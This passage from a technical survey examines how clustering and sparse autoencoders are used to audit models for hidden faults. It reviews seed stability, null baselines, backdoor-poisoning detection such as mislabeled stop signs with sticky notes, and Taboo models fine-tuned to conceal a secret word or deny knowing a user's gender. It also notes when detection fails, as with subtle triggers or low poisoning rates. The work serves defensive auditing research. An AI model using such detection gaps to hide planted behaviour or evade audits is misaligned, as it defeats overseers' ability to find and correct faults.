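An auditor who uses clustering should compare the variance the clusters explain with the variance explained when clustering matched normal data, and look for gaps between neighbouring clusters. The auditor can also repeat the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights, which can show which clusters depend on training. For instance, some of the clusters for the word "in" in Qwen2.5-7B might also appear in a random copy.

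If the audit compares clusters with known categories, chance can also make small clusters look meaningful. Suppose half the prompts are harmful. A random cluster of two will contain only harmful prompts about one time in four, and a random cluster of ten about one time in 1,000. Rumbelow checked for this by shuffling the harmful and harmless labels while keeping the regions fixed. In models without instruction tuning, the share of harmful prompts in purely harmful regions fell to almost zero.

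Rumbelow also clustered the prompts by their words and word pairs, without using a model. This put 27% of harmful prompts in purely harmful clusters. Regions built from the instruction-tuned models' activations captured at least 99% at the best layers, so vocabulary alone does not explain most of the separation.

For t-SNE and UMAP, the auditor can map matched normal data with the same settings and see whether similar clumps appear. The auditor can also shuffle each dimension separately across activations. This preserves the values in each dimension but destroys the relationships between dimensions, so it is a weaker reference when those relationships don't involve clusters. Any apparent group should also be distinct in the original activations. A self-organizing map needs the same comparisons because its units divide a continuous cloud, as k-means does.

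For SAEs, the random model is a check on whether the labels could come from the text alone, and the frozen baselines show how much the learned directions contribute. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the SAE, using several seeds where possible, and examining each measure separately. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends comparing the similarity between runs with the similarity between random dictionaries. With limited compute, reconstruction could appear to level off while the similarity between learned dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the random level.

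These tests can detect false features but not missed ones. To measure how often a method misses features, an auditor can add a known vector to a small fraction of activations before training and check whether the method learns a unit for it. Repeating this with different frequencies and vector lengths would show roughly how rare or weak a pattern can be before the method misses it.

The auditor should also run the whole investigation, including ranking and labelling, on a comparable model without the suspected fault. If that run produces equally alarming reports, the reports on the audited model are weak evidence of a problem.

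## Whether repeated runs agree

The easiest check on an unsupervised method is to run it again with a different seed, which requires no labels or second model. Comparing the results takes some care because the units come in an arbitrary order, so cluster 12 in one run may correspond to cluster 840 in the next.

### Comparing two groupings

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) gets around the numbering by looking at pairs of points. In the earlier six-point example, k-means began with the clusters {A, B} and {C, D, E, F} and ended with {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}. Treat these as the results of two runs. Six points form 15 pairs. One grouping puts seven pairs together, the other puts six together, and four pairs are together in both. If the clusters kept their sizes but had random members, the expected overlap would be 7 × 6 / 15 = 2.8 pairs. The index is

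ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32

where 6.5, the average of seven and six, stands for perfect overlap. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0.

The correction for chance matters a lot when there are many clusters. Two random groupings into 1,000 equal clusters agree on 99.8% of pairs because both keep nearly every pair apart. Adjusted mutual information similarly corrects mutual information, which measures how well one grouping predicts the other. A simpler measure, the minimal matching distance, is the smallest share of points that must change cluster to make the groupings identical. Here it is one in six, since only C moves.

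### Comparing two dictionaries

For dictionaries, researchers usually pair each element of one run with a different element of the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching. Suppose two runs each learn three directions in the plane. The first run's directions are at 0, 40 and 150 degrees, and the second run's are at 10, 80 and 205 degrees. These are the cosines:

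| | 10° | 80° | 205° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 0.17 | −0.91 |
| 40° | 0.87 | 0.77 | −0.97 |
| 150° | −0.77 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

The best one-to-one matching follows the diagonal, with cosines of 0.98, 0.77 and 0.57. If the threshold for counting an element as shared is 0.5, the runs share all three elements. At 0.7 they share two, and at 0.8 only one. Matching each element to its nearest neighbour, even if that neighbour is already matched, raises the second cosine to 0.87, so the runs share two elements instead of one at the 0.8 threshold.

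Averaging the cosines avoids the need for a threshold, but the result is harder to interpret. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found an average of about 0.5 between TopK SAEs trained on an image model, and took this as a first sign that half the concepts survive a new seed. The average would be the same if every element had moved by 60 degrees and none had survived. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the distribution of cosines. Paulo and Belrose plotted theirs and found two peaks, one of close matches and one of poor ones.

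### SAEs that differ only in the seed

Paulo and Belrose counted an element as shared only if its encoder direction and its dictionary direction both matched those of the same element in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Under this rule, SAEs with 131,000 elements on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of them, and two SAEs with about 32,000 elements on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and on average about 35% of one run's elements still had no match in any of the other eight.

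Many of these unmatched elements had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. The element it was paired with in the other run responded to short fragments inside longer words.

Agreement between runs fell as the dictionary grew or as more elements were active at once, and it rose with longer training. Pairs of runs of the small, 15-element SAE from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* shared 80% to 100% of their elements.

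Dictionaries that start from the same seed can look more alike than they otherwise would. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, used the same seed. They suspect this helped another team match elements so well between neighbouring layers.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 elements, and kept the order of the data fixed so that only the starting weights differed. For each element of one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a dictionary direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, an element reappeared in about 75% of those runs, but few elements were near that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%.

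The type of SAE made a large difference. In these results from the same layer, "stable" and "unstable" refer to those two extremes:

| SAE type | Active elements | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

ReLU SAEs agreed most across runs but had the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU matched the larger TopK setting's explained variance with a third as many unstable elements, so good reconstruction alone doesn't explain poor agreement. More training reduced the share of unstable elements in the main TopK setting, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

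The 75% and 30% figures come from different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder directions to agree, so the gap does not show that either study is wrong. Gerasimov and colleagues also let several elements share a partner, but this explains little of the gap, because one-to-one matching gave nearly the same matched elements.

### Weak elements in a repeatable space

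In GPT-2, unstable elements were active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%. The unstable elements' labels tended to describe spelling, such as words starting with "Tor", while stable elements more often had labels like "the phrase 'so as to'". Given only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds with 88% accuracy. Removing unstable elements damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

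These are averages over ordinary text, where a rare element has few chances to affect the result. An auditor looking for a behaviour with an unusual trigger, perhaps a particular string of characters, has good reason to keep rare elements that respond to spelling.

Two runs can also learn different elements that span the same space. Suppose one run learns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (0.67, 0.67, 0.33), (−0.67, 0.33, 0.67) and (0.33, −0.67, 0.67). Both sets span the same three dimensions, but the cosine between an element of one and an element of the other never exceeds 0.67, so no elements match at a threshold of 0.7.

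Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the main directions spanned by one run's unstable elements accounted for another run's unstable elements almost as well as for its own. They then built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, while elements for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Curved structure could have a similar effect, because many sets of elements can cover it equally well.

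The GPT-2 result is less striking than "a shared subspace" suggests. By the paper's measure, the unstable elements occupy about 60% as many dimensions as the activations have. A random subspace of that size would hold, on average, about 60% of a random vector's squared length. The experiment on artificial data shows that the explanation is possible, but the researchers don't claim that it accounts for every unstable element.

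### Tying elements to the data

Fel and colleagues tried to stabilise SAEs by restricting where elements can point. They summarised the activations with 32,000 k-means centroids and made each dictionary element a weighted average of these, plus a small correction:

D = WC + Λ

The rows of C are the centroids, each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to 1, and Λ is the correction. On the image model DINOv2, the average matched cosine between runs rose from 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.93, with almost the same explained variance (89.3% against 89.5%). Two older forms of matrix factorisation were equally repeatable but explained only 67% and 55% of the variance.

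Two details make the gain hard to interpret. In the published code, the centroids stay fixed and W starts with each element assigned to one centroid, so if repeated runs use the same centroids, their dictionaries start out identical, much like the SAEs in Gemma Scope. The elements also resemble one another more than the TopK SAE's do, which makes close matches easier to find. A single direction accounts for about 17% of their total squared length, compared with 0.7% for the TopK SAE.

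The restriction also helped in a separate test. Fel and colleagues made collages of four known objects and looked for an element that detected each object. On DINOv2, the restricted SAE reached 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for the TopK SAE. But nobody has shown the same benefit on language models. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from the method on text, and a later attempt to include it in a comparison of SAEs also failed.

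### Pooling several runs

A more direct remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the elements that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the elements of independent runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 elements that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as a normal SAE. It scored slightly better on detecting properties with a single element (0.673 against 0.656) and on label accuracy, and slightly worse on two tests of changing the model's behaviour. The further training made some elements less repeatable again, which suggests that unstable elements help with reconstruction.

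In an open-ended audit, it may be better to keep every distinct element instead of only the recurring ones. This covers more possible problems, but the dictionary is harder for others to reproduce and the auditor has a longer list to read. If a relevant element appears in one run out of five on average, a single run misses it 80% of the time, five runs all miss it 33% of the time, and ten runs all miss it 11% of the time.

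### Searching for each code

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute part of the disagreement to the encoder. As the (1.5, 2) example showed, a single pass can miss an element that a search would find, and training then adjusts the dictionary to fit a poor code. Their method, ConSDL, uses classical sparse coding to search for the code of every activation. It then recalculates the amounts without the L1 penalty, to undo the shrinkage, and penalises elements that are active together and point in similar directions.

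The ConSDL study compared the method with six kinds of SAE on two image models and two small language models, using three seeds and 36 settings. It measured the cosine similarity between the directions of matched elements and the correlation between their activations across inputs. The second measure is closer to what an auditor sees, because labels come from the texts that activate an element. ConSDL averaged 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for activations, which is 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the six SAEs.

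ConSDL's gains shrink to 1.9% and 13.3% when it is compared with the strongest SAE on each measure. On Pythia 160M, it was 0.8% worse than the best SAE on directions and 1.1% better on amounts. No single SAE was close on both measures, so ConSDL still has an advantage, but most of it comes from the image models. The search is also slow. With the largest Pythia dictionary, training took about ten times as long per token as it did for a TopK SAE, and encoding took 22 times as long. Choi and colleagues did not test models with billions of parameters.

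Their experiments also showed that near-copies can inflate matched cosine. Without the penalty on similar elements, the score on the image model CLIP was 0.85 instead of 0.78, but thousands of the elements were near-copies of one another. A direction with ten copies in each run contributes ten good matches to the average. When the researchers removed the copies, the score fell to 0.78.

### Jumps and restarts in k-means

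Runs of k-means can differ in two ways, which von Luxburg's *Clustering Stability* (2010) calls jittering and jumping. Cluster boundaries jitter when a new sample of data shifts the centroids slightly. The algorithm jumps when different starting centroids lead it to a different local optimum. Von Luxburg expects jumps to matter more, because they usually change the clusters more.

Restarts can prevent some jumps. In the earlier rectangle, a purely random start led to the poor division one time in three, so the chance of ten starts all failing is one in 59,049. The odds are much worse with more clusters. When groups are far apart, centroids tend to stay in the group where they started. With 20 equal groups and 20 random starting points, the chance that each group gets exactly one is about one in 43 million. K-means++ improves these odds considerably, but the auditor should still measure agreement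 between complete runs, each with its own restarts.

Repeated runs sometimes jump between equally good solutions. Suppose the data form two distant groups of 100 points and k is 3. One run splits the first group in half, and another splits the second. Their ARI is only 0.46, although both runs separated the two groups. More restarts would not help, because the two solutions have the same J.

There appears to be no published seed test of k-means on the token activations of a large language model. The closest results use other vectors:

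- *Clozing the Gap* (2026) ran k-means five times for each of several values of k on GPT-2's token embeddings. The ARI fell as k grew but stayed far above zero.
- *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025) clustered short texts using one vector per text from the small model MiniLM. It repeated the clustering 100 times with new seeds, and did the same with 80% of the data and with 80% of the dimensions. Agreement changed little beyond ten clusters.
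- *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) sorted 1,625 reasoning traces from the model Qwen3 into four clusters, then assigned traces from a second model to them. The cluster that received most of the second model's traces was the same as in the original analysis in 42 of 50 runs. The paper calls its finding robust, but about one run in six would have singled out a different cluster.

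None of these provides much evidence about the thousands of clusters in a tree like the one for Qwen2.5-7B. Theory doesn't either, because von Luxburg limits the conclusions about k-means to data with around ten true clusters, not 100.

### Exemplar Partitioning in shuffled order

Exemplar Partitioning's regions depend on which activations it processes first, even though it has no random starting weights. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Rumbelow built five dictionaries from shuffled data at each of three thresholds and matched the regions' means one to one across dictionaries.

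A statistic from a single run gave a fair indication of which regions would return:

D = log₁₀(n · c²)

Here n is the number of activations in the region, and c is the length of their average after each is rescaled to length one. If all the activations point the same way, c is 1. A region with 1,000 activations and c = 0.5 has a D of 2.4, while one with five activations and c = 0.9 has a D of 0.6. The rank correlation between D and a region's average matched cosine was about 0.68. The matched cosine averaged about 0.81 in the fifth of regions with the highest D and about 0.60 in the fifth with the lowest.

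Most of this predictive power comes from a region's size, since the number of members alone gave a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65. Rumbelow suggests setting aside regions with a low D before interpreting them. This would save time but remove many of the small regions, which are the method's main advantage over k-means when searching for rare behaviour.

A cosine of 0.60 may also be close to the lowest possible score here. Each finished dictionary covers nearly all the activations, so almost any region has a nearby region in the other run, whether or not the two correspond. The averages also leave out regions that were left unmatched because the other dictionary was smaller.

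### Maps from different starts

De Bodt, Cottrell and Verleysen (2002), in *Statistical tools to assess the reliability of self-organizing maps*, propose a test based on the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement. They train a map on each sample and count how often two data points land on the same or adjacent units. On a 10 by 10 map, a unit away from the edge has a neighbourhood of nine units, including itself, so two points would land together by chance in about 9% of maps. If a pair lands together in at least 15 of 100 maps, that is significantly more often than chance at the 5% level. An auditor can then ignore pairs that were close on one map only by accident.

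Positions on t-SNE maps from different runs cannot be compared directly, because rotating or mirroring a map leaves its objective unchanged. The arrangement of distant groups also has little effect on the objective, so it depends largely on the starting positions. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, traced a reported advantage of UMAP over t-SNE to these starting positions. The usual UMAP software started from an informative layout, while the usual t-SNE software started from random positions. When both methods started the same way, they preserved large-scale structure about equally well.

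Starting every run from the first two principal components makes t-SNE maps look much more alike, but it also hides the uncertainty about where distant groups belong. A better test is to run t-SNE from several random starts and check whether each activation keeps the same neighbours.

### Why these scores cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line up the results and pick the most reliable method:

| Source | Units per run | What changed between runs | Result |
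|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 131,000 SAE elements | Starting weights | 30% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 SAE elements | Starting weights | 75% average reappearance |
| Choi and colleagues | 3,072 to 12,288 ConSDL elements | Starting weights and data order | 0.84 average cosine |
| Rumbelow | About 300 to 4,900 regions | Data order | 0.60 to 0.81 average cosine, lowest and highest fifths |

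A cosine of 0.81 between region means can't be compared directly with 30% of elements shared, because the first is an average similarity, the second is a count above a threshold, and they come from different models. Their chance levels also differ, since random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, while regions that together cover the data always have near neighbours. For clustering, von Luxburg shows that measured disagreement grows with the number of clusters, k, even when the data have no real clusters, and describes correcting for this by dividing by the disagreement on reference data without structure.

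A fair comparison would give every method the same activations from the same layer and change the same things between runs. It would also use the same number of units for every method or, better, run each method at several sizes, because equal numbers of clusters and dictionary elements do not give equal detail. It could then score agreement on something all the methods produce, such as each unit's 100 highest-scoring tokens, and repeat the calculation on matched null data to find each method's chance level. Choi and colleagues did part of this on CLIP by matching elements according to the images that activated them. The ranking of the seven methods did not change, but all seven were forms of dictionary learning.

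### Whether agreement implies truth

K-means can give the same wrong answer in every run. Suppose three groups of n points each sit at 0, 4 and 10 on a line, and k is 2. By Ward's formula, merging the first two groups raises the k-means objective J by 8n, and merging the last two raises it by 18n. If k-means always found the lowest J, it would merge the first two groups every time, and the runs would agree without showing that there are three groups.

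Von Luxburg reviews a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues that generalizes this. If one division has a lower J than all others, ideal k-means becomes perfectly stable as the data grow, whether or not k is right. For example, the evenly filled line from the discussion of null tests has no groups, yet its best division into two always cuts at the middle. Symmetry can make even ideal k-means unstable. When groups at 0, 5 and 10 are divided into two, the two possible mergers give the same J, so small differences between samples determine which one k-means returns.

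K-means as run in practice is more informative because it can get stuck in a local optimum. With well-separated groups and sensible starting points, it tends to be stable at the right k and unstable when k is too large. When k is too small, it can be stable or unstable. Von Luxburg also explains that large disagreement between runs usually means a boundary runs through a dense part of the data, but such a boundary does not always produce large disagreement. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to doubt a boundary, and a stronger one than agreement is to trust it.

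Repeated runs of dictionary learning can also make the same mistake. The L1 penalty favours absorption, so every run may learn a "begins with S" element that does not activate on "short". The runs would agree, but an auditor who assumed the element covered all words beginning with S would be wrong.

Choi and colleagues offer the best evidence that agreement between runs tracks how well a method recovers the true features. They generated activations from known features, varying the number of features from 3,072 to 12,288 and how unequal their frequencies were. Across methods and settings, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions and at 0.99 with recovery of the true amounts. On this data, one could judge a method fairly well from agreement alone, without knowing the true features.

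However, the data suited dictionary learning because every activation was a sparse sum of directions. Features also occurred independently, so no feature always came with another, as "labrador" does with "dog", and there was little reason for absorption or hedging. Part of the correlation between agreement and recovery is also unavoidable, because two runs that both recover the truth must agree. High agreement with poor recovery would mislead an auditor, but it was unlikely in these settings. Choi and colleagues themselves say that agreement does not establish recovery.

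If two elements from different runs each have a cosine of at least 0.95 with the same true direction, each is within about 18 degrees of it. The two are then within about 36 degrees of each other, so their cosine is at least 0.80. A matched pair with a cosine below 0.80 therefore cannot both be that close to one feature. Higher agreement doesn't show that either element is close to a feature, because the training objective can bias both runs in the same way.

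A poor match between runs does not show which run is wrong. An alarming element that appears in only one of five runs may be an accident of training or a rare feature that the other four had no room for. Training with more seeds would show how often the element recurs, but finding out whether the model uses it requires changing the activation and observing the model's behaviour.

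## Audits that used clustering

An image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag provides some of the best evidence that clustering can expose a hidden fault. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers for PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object. The faulty classifier was an older design, not a neural network. Its average precision on horses was 80%, against 82% for a neural network, so the fault was not apparent from the scores.

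The researchers clustered explanations instead of activations. Each explanation was a heatmap of how much every pixel contributed to the answer "horse". They made each heatmap by passing the classifier's output score back step by step, dividing it in proportion to what each input had contributed. For example, if a unit received 2 from one input and 1 from another and has a score of 6 to pass back, those inputs get 4 and 2. The pixel values in the heatmap add up to the output score.

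They then shrank the heatmaps to a common size, linked each to its nearest neighbours, and used spectral clustering, which looks for groups with few links between them. The method works from the matrix

L = D − W

where W has a 1 for every linked pair of heatmaps, and D lists how many links each heatmap has. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of completely separate groups. If five heatmaps form a linked pair and a linked triangle, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have some links between them, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

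The horse heatmaps formed four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and other signs of a riding event in another. In the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, it relied on a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

Editing the photographs confirmed the finding. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer labelled the photograph "horse", and when they added a tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it "horse". Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network's predictions.

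Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, however. Clustering did reveal a new fault in the neural network. That network takes square images, so the software padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. Around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to treat it as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

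Clustering heatmaps works best for cues that appear in the same place in many pictures. A tag in a random position would produce a different heatmap each time, and a slight colour cast would spread over the whole picture. The groups must also be distinct. In a demonstration with four artificial groups whose centres were 2 units apart, the jump in the eigenvalues was clear when each group had a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.4, but not when it was 0.8.

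### Poisoned training data

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) clustered activations to find training examples that an attacker had planted. In one of their tests, the planted examples were pictures of stop signs with sticky notes on them, falsely labeled "speed limit". A network trained on this data classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with a sticky note as a speed limit sign. The researchers expected the network's activations for these stop signs to differ from those for real speed limit signs, because it gives the two the same label for different reasons.

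Their method has three steps:

1. Train the network on the suspect data and record its last hidden layer for every training example.
2. Sort the activations by label and reduce each one to ten numbers.
3. Run k-means with k = 2 on each label separately.

With 10% of the data poisoned, clustering the network's activations separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the images themselves was only 58.6% accurate, worse than the 90% from labeling every image clean. The activation method made no errors on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poisoned, or on film reviews with 10% poisoned. It was also 99.9% accurate when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. They suggest that this was because training did not require the network to distinguish those digits.

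K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the auditor still has to decide whether the smaller one is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried several checks on poisoned and clean versions of ten classes:

| Check | Poisoned versions | Clean versions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Retraining ratio | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315.5 |

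To compute the retraining ratio, an auditor trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the examples left out. The ratio is the number classified as their given label divided by the number classified as the most common other label. A network trained without the mislabelled stop signs tends to classify them as stop signs, so the ratio is near zero. Only this check separated poisoned from clean classes by a wide margin. The gap statistic, which can in principle show that data are best left as one cluster, was largely unsuccessful.

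The researchers also repaired a network by giving the poisoned digits their correct labels and training it further. On a test set with poisoned and clean digits, the error fell from over 31% to under 2% for every digit.

A smaller share of poisoned examples would be harder to find, because splitting the clean examples may reduce the squared distances within clusters, which k-means minimizes, more than separating a rare group would. If the poisoned share falls from 10% to 1% at the same distance from the clean examples, the reduction from separating it falls to about a ninth. If the attacker's mark is subtle, the poisoned examples may not form a separate cluster. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel mark in a small photograph.

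Networks can also develop similar weaknesses without an attacker. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied the method to these weaknesses, and the silhouette scores did not separate sets containing trigger images from clean sets. Many clean sets had higher scores, so the check would have raised false alarms.

### Secret words in language models

The closest thing to a shared test of clustering and SAEs uses language models that play the word game Taboo. Each is a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 of these models in May 2025 for *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. The secret word did not appear in the training conversations, so each model had to infer it from the hints.

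Rumbelow tested Exemplar Partitioning, which builds regions around observed activations, on 21 Taboo models. For each model, the procedure was:

1. Take 500 transcripts of the game and record layer 32 at the two formatting tokens that open each of the model's turns. These tokens are always the same, so they cannot contain the secret word.
2. Build a dictionary of regions from these activations.
3. Run the original Gemma on the same transcripts and assign its activations to the same regions.
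4. Keep only the regions that contain activations from the fine-tuned model and none from the original.
5. Label each remaining region with the vocabulary tokens whose embeddings are most similar to its mean.

In 17 of the 21 models, the secret word was among the top four tokens of at least one new region, and in 12 of those it came first. For "book" and "song", a new region had related words such as "novels" and "musicians", which brings the total to 19. The method found nothing for "rock" or "salt", even at six other layers.

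Chance cannot explain this result. The largest dictionary had 121 regions, so the top four tokens from each would total at most 484, about 0.5% of a vocabulary of more than 89,000.

Rumbelow picked the best region for each model by looking for the known word. An auditor who didn't know the word would need a rule for choosing among the new regions. One such rule is to take the two regions where the fine-tuned model's activations most outnumber the original's. This revealed the word in 13 of the 21 models. The misses included "cat", "chair", "cloud" and "blue", although each of these four had a readable region among the other new regions.

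In a further test on five models, another language model tried to guess the word using tokens from the top-ranked region. The tokens improved the guesses for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but worsened them for "chair" and "flag". The region for "chair" gave the tokens "Sure" and "OK", and the one for "flag" often led to the guess "banner".

The choice of layer also matters. The secret word "gold" ranked first or second at layers 28, 32 and 36, but below 20,000th at layer 20. The May study had already identified layer 32 as a good choice by checking where known secret words appeared, which auditors cannot do when the secret is unknown.

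### SAEs and simpler readouts on the Taboo models

In the May study, the researchers applied a public SAE with 16,000 elements to layer 32 while each model gave a hint. They ranked the elements by their average activation over the response. To score the results, they used elements they had matched by hand to the secret words, one for each word except "dance", which had two. Across ten requests for a hint, the right element was among the top five at least once for 55% of the models.

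The logit lens, a simpler method, did better, at 75%. It treats a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the tokens the model would then predict. A second language model that was given only the hints did better than both methods. With one guess per hint, it guessed the word at least once for 95% of the Taboo models.

In October 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues used new Taboo models for the secret words "gold", "moon" and "flag" in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation during training. Earlier Taboo models, trained without it, had learned activation patterns biased towards the secret word, which made methods that read activations look unrealistically effective.

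This time a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, read one exchange and made one guess. It was right 42% of the time without help. The researchers then gave it tokens from one of several readouts of layer 32, taken at the formatting tokens that open the Taboo model's turn:

| Information added to the exchange | From the Taboo model | From the original Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens closest to the top SAE elements | 85% | 9% |
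| Written descriptions of the top SAE elements | 62% | 19% |
| Tokens from the logit lens | 84% | 19% |
| Tokens closest to the activation itself | 85% | 30% |

The researchers ranked sparse autoencoder (SAE) elements by average activation times log(1/d), where d is the share of ordinary tokens that activate the element. An element active on one token in 1,000 therefore gets ten times the weight of one active on half of all tokens. The same readouts from the original Gemma supplied irrelevant words, which lowered the guesser's accuracy below 42%.

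When the model was told to reveal the secret word instead of being asked for a hint, every readout in the table was less than 5% accurate. A model can refuse to reveal the word without using it internally, so a readout may have nothing to detect.

The researchers trained other models to assume that the user was of a particular gender and to deny knowing it. SAE descriptions did best among the readouts on these models, raising the guesser's accuracy from 52% to 85%, compared with 68% for the logit lens. There is no corresponding result for clustering.

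### Why the Taboo results do not rank the methods

| | Rumbelow | Cywiński and colleagues, May | Cywiński and colleagues, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Exemplar Partitioning | SAE elements | Tokens from SAE elements |
| Secret words | 21 | 20 | 3 |
| Text | 500 transcripts per model | 10 requests for a hint | 100 prompts, 10 responses each |
| Tokens read | Two formatting tokens per turn | The whole response | Two formatting tokens |
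| Role of the original Gemma | Selects new regions | None | Separate control |
| What counts as success | Word in the top four tokens of any new region | Word's element in the top five for any request | Correct single guess by another model |
| Result | 17 of 21 (81%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 85% |

The 81% and 55% figures both depend on someone who knows the answer, but the 81% figure allows a search through every new region, while the 55% figure allows only five elements per request. The 85% figure required a model to guess without being given the answer, though the model could also use the hint.

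How the models were trained may matter as much as these differences. Rumbelow's 21 words are the 20 from the May study plus "cat", but the paper does not specify which version of the models was used. If the models were trained without unrelated conversation, the success of Exemplar Partitioning could partly reflect the bias that the October study tried to remove.

It is also unclear how much the clusters contributed. In October, comparing single activations with token embeddings worked as well as the SAE, without any dictionary. Rumbelow used the same comparison to label regions. A useful control would be to subtract the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's and label the difference. This might have been enough to find "dance", whose region had 315 members, but averaging over all the activations could have hidden "cloud", whose region had only five.

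### Comparing clusters before and after fine-tuning

A dictionary covers everything in the text, including greetings, punctuation and ordinary topics, and most of this was already in the model before fine-tuning. The auditor can compare the fine-tuned model with the original and set aside the regions both models share. For example, if 30 regions out of 5,000 contain no activations from the original, the auditor can start with those 30 without having to guess what the fault is.

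However, small regions can look new by accident. All the member counts that Rumbelow reports for the Taboo regions are multiples of five, perhaps because each opening prompt appears in five transcripts. If so, a region with five members, like the one for "cloud", may come from a single prompt. Its lack of activations from the original model would then be weak evidence that the region is new, and an auditor would have to rely on its label. An auditor could fine-tune a second copy of the model on unrelated conversations and repeat the comparison to see how many regions look new after harmless training.

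Rumbelow also compared clusters before and after instruction tuning, the broad training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The inputs were 1,176 harmful requests and as many harmless ones. Before tuning, no more than 23% of the harmful requests in Gemma-2-2B fell in regions that contained only harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 23% to 53% at layers 10 to 14. After tuning, nearly all the harmful requests fell in such regions at both models' best layers. The tuned models had almost the same number of regions in total, but Llama divided the harmful requests among 91 regions and Gemma among 37.

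The tuned models in this comparison answered some of the harmful requests, and nearly all of those requests (32 of 34 for Gemma and 75 of 78 for Llama) still fell in purely harmful regions. This suggests that the models represented the requests as harmful but failed at a later stage to refuse them. Finding this pattern required labels for harmful and harmless requests, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not have such labels. Broad training also changes a model far more than training on a word game does, so the list of new regions would probably be much longer than for a Taboo model.

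### When there is no clean original

An outside auditor may have only the finished model, with no earlier version to compare it with. Even with an earlier version, the comparison would miss a fault that version already had, such as one from the original training data. Activations from both versions would fall in the region associated with the fault, so the auditor would discard that region as old.

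A model from another developer is a poor substitute. Rumbelow matched regions between Gemma and Llama using the prompts that had created them. The method takes the prompt that created a Gemma region and finds the Llama region that contains it, then takes the prompt that created the Llama region and finds the Gemma region that contains it. The two regions match if this is the original Gemma region. Averaged over all pairs of layers, only 32% of the tuned Gemma's regions matched, so about two-thirds would look new even though nobody had planted anything in them.

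Matching worked better for purely harmful regions. At the layers that best separated harmful from harmless requests, 25 of Gemma's 37 harmful regions matched, compared with about three expected by chance. Comparing models from different developers may therefore be useful for a topic that both models represent in similar ways, but it does not produce a short list of suspicious regions.

An auditor can also look for differences within one model. Lapuschkin's and Chen's teams both took inputs that received the same answer and used clustering to find different reasons for it. Language models produce open-ended text rather than choosing from a fixed set of answers, so an auditor can instead sample many continuations of a prompt and group them.

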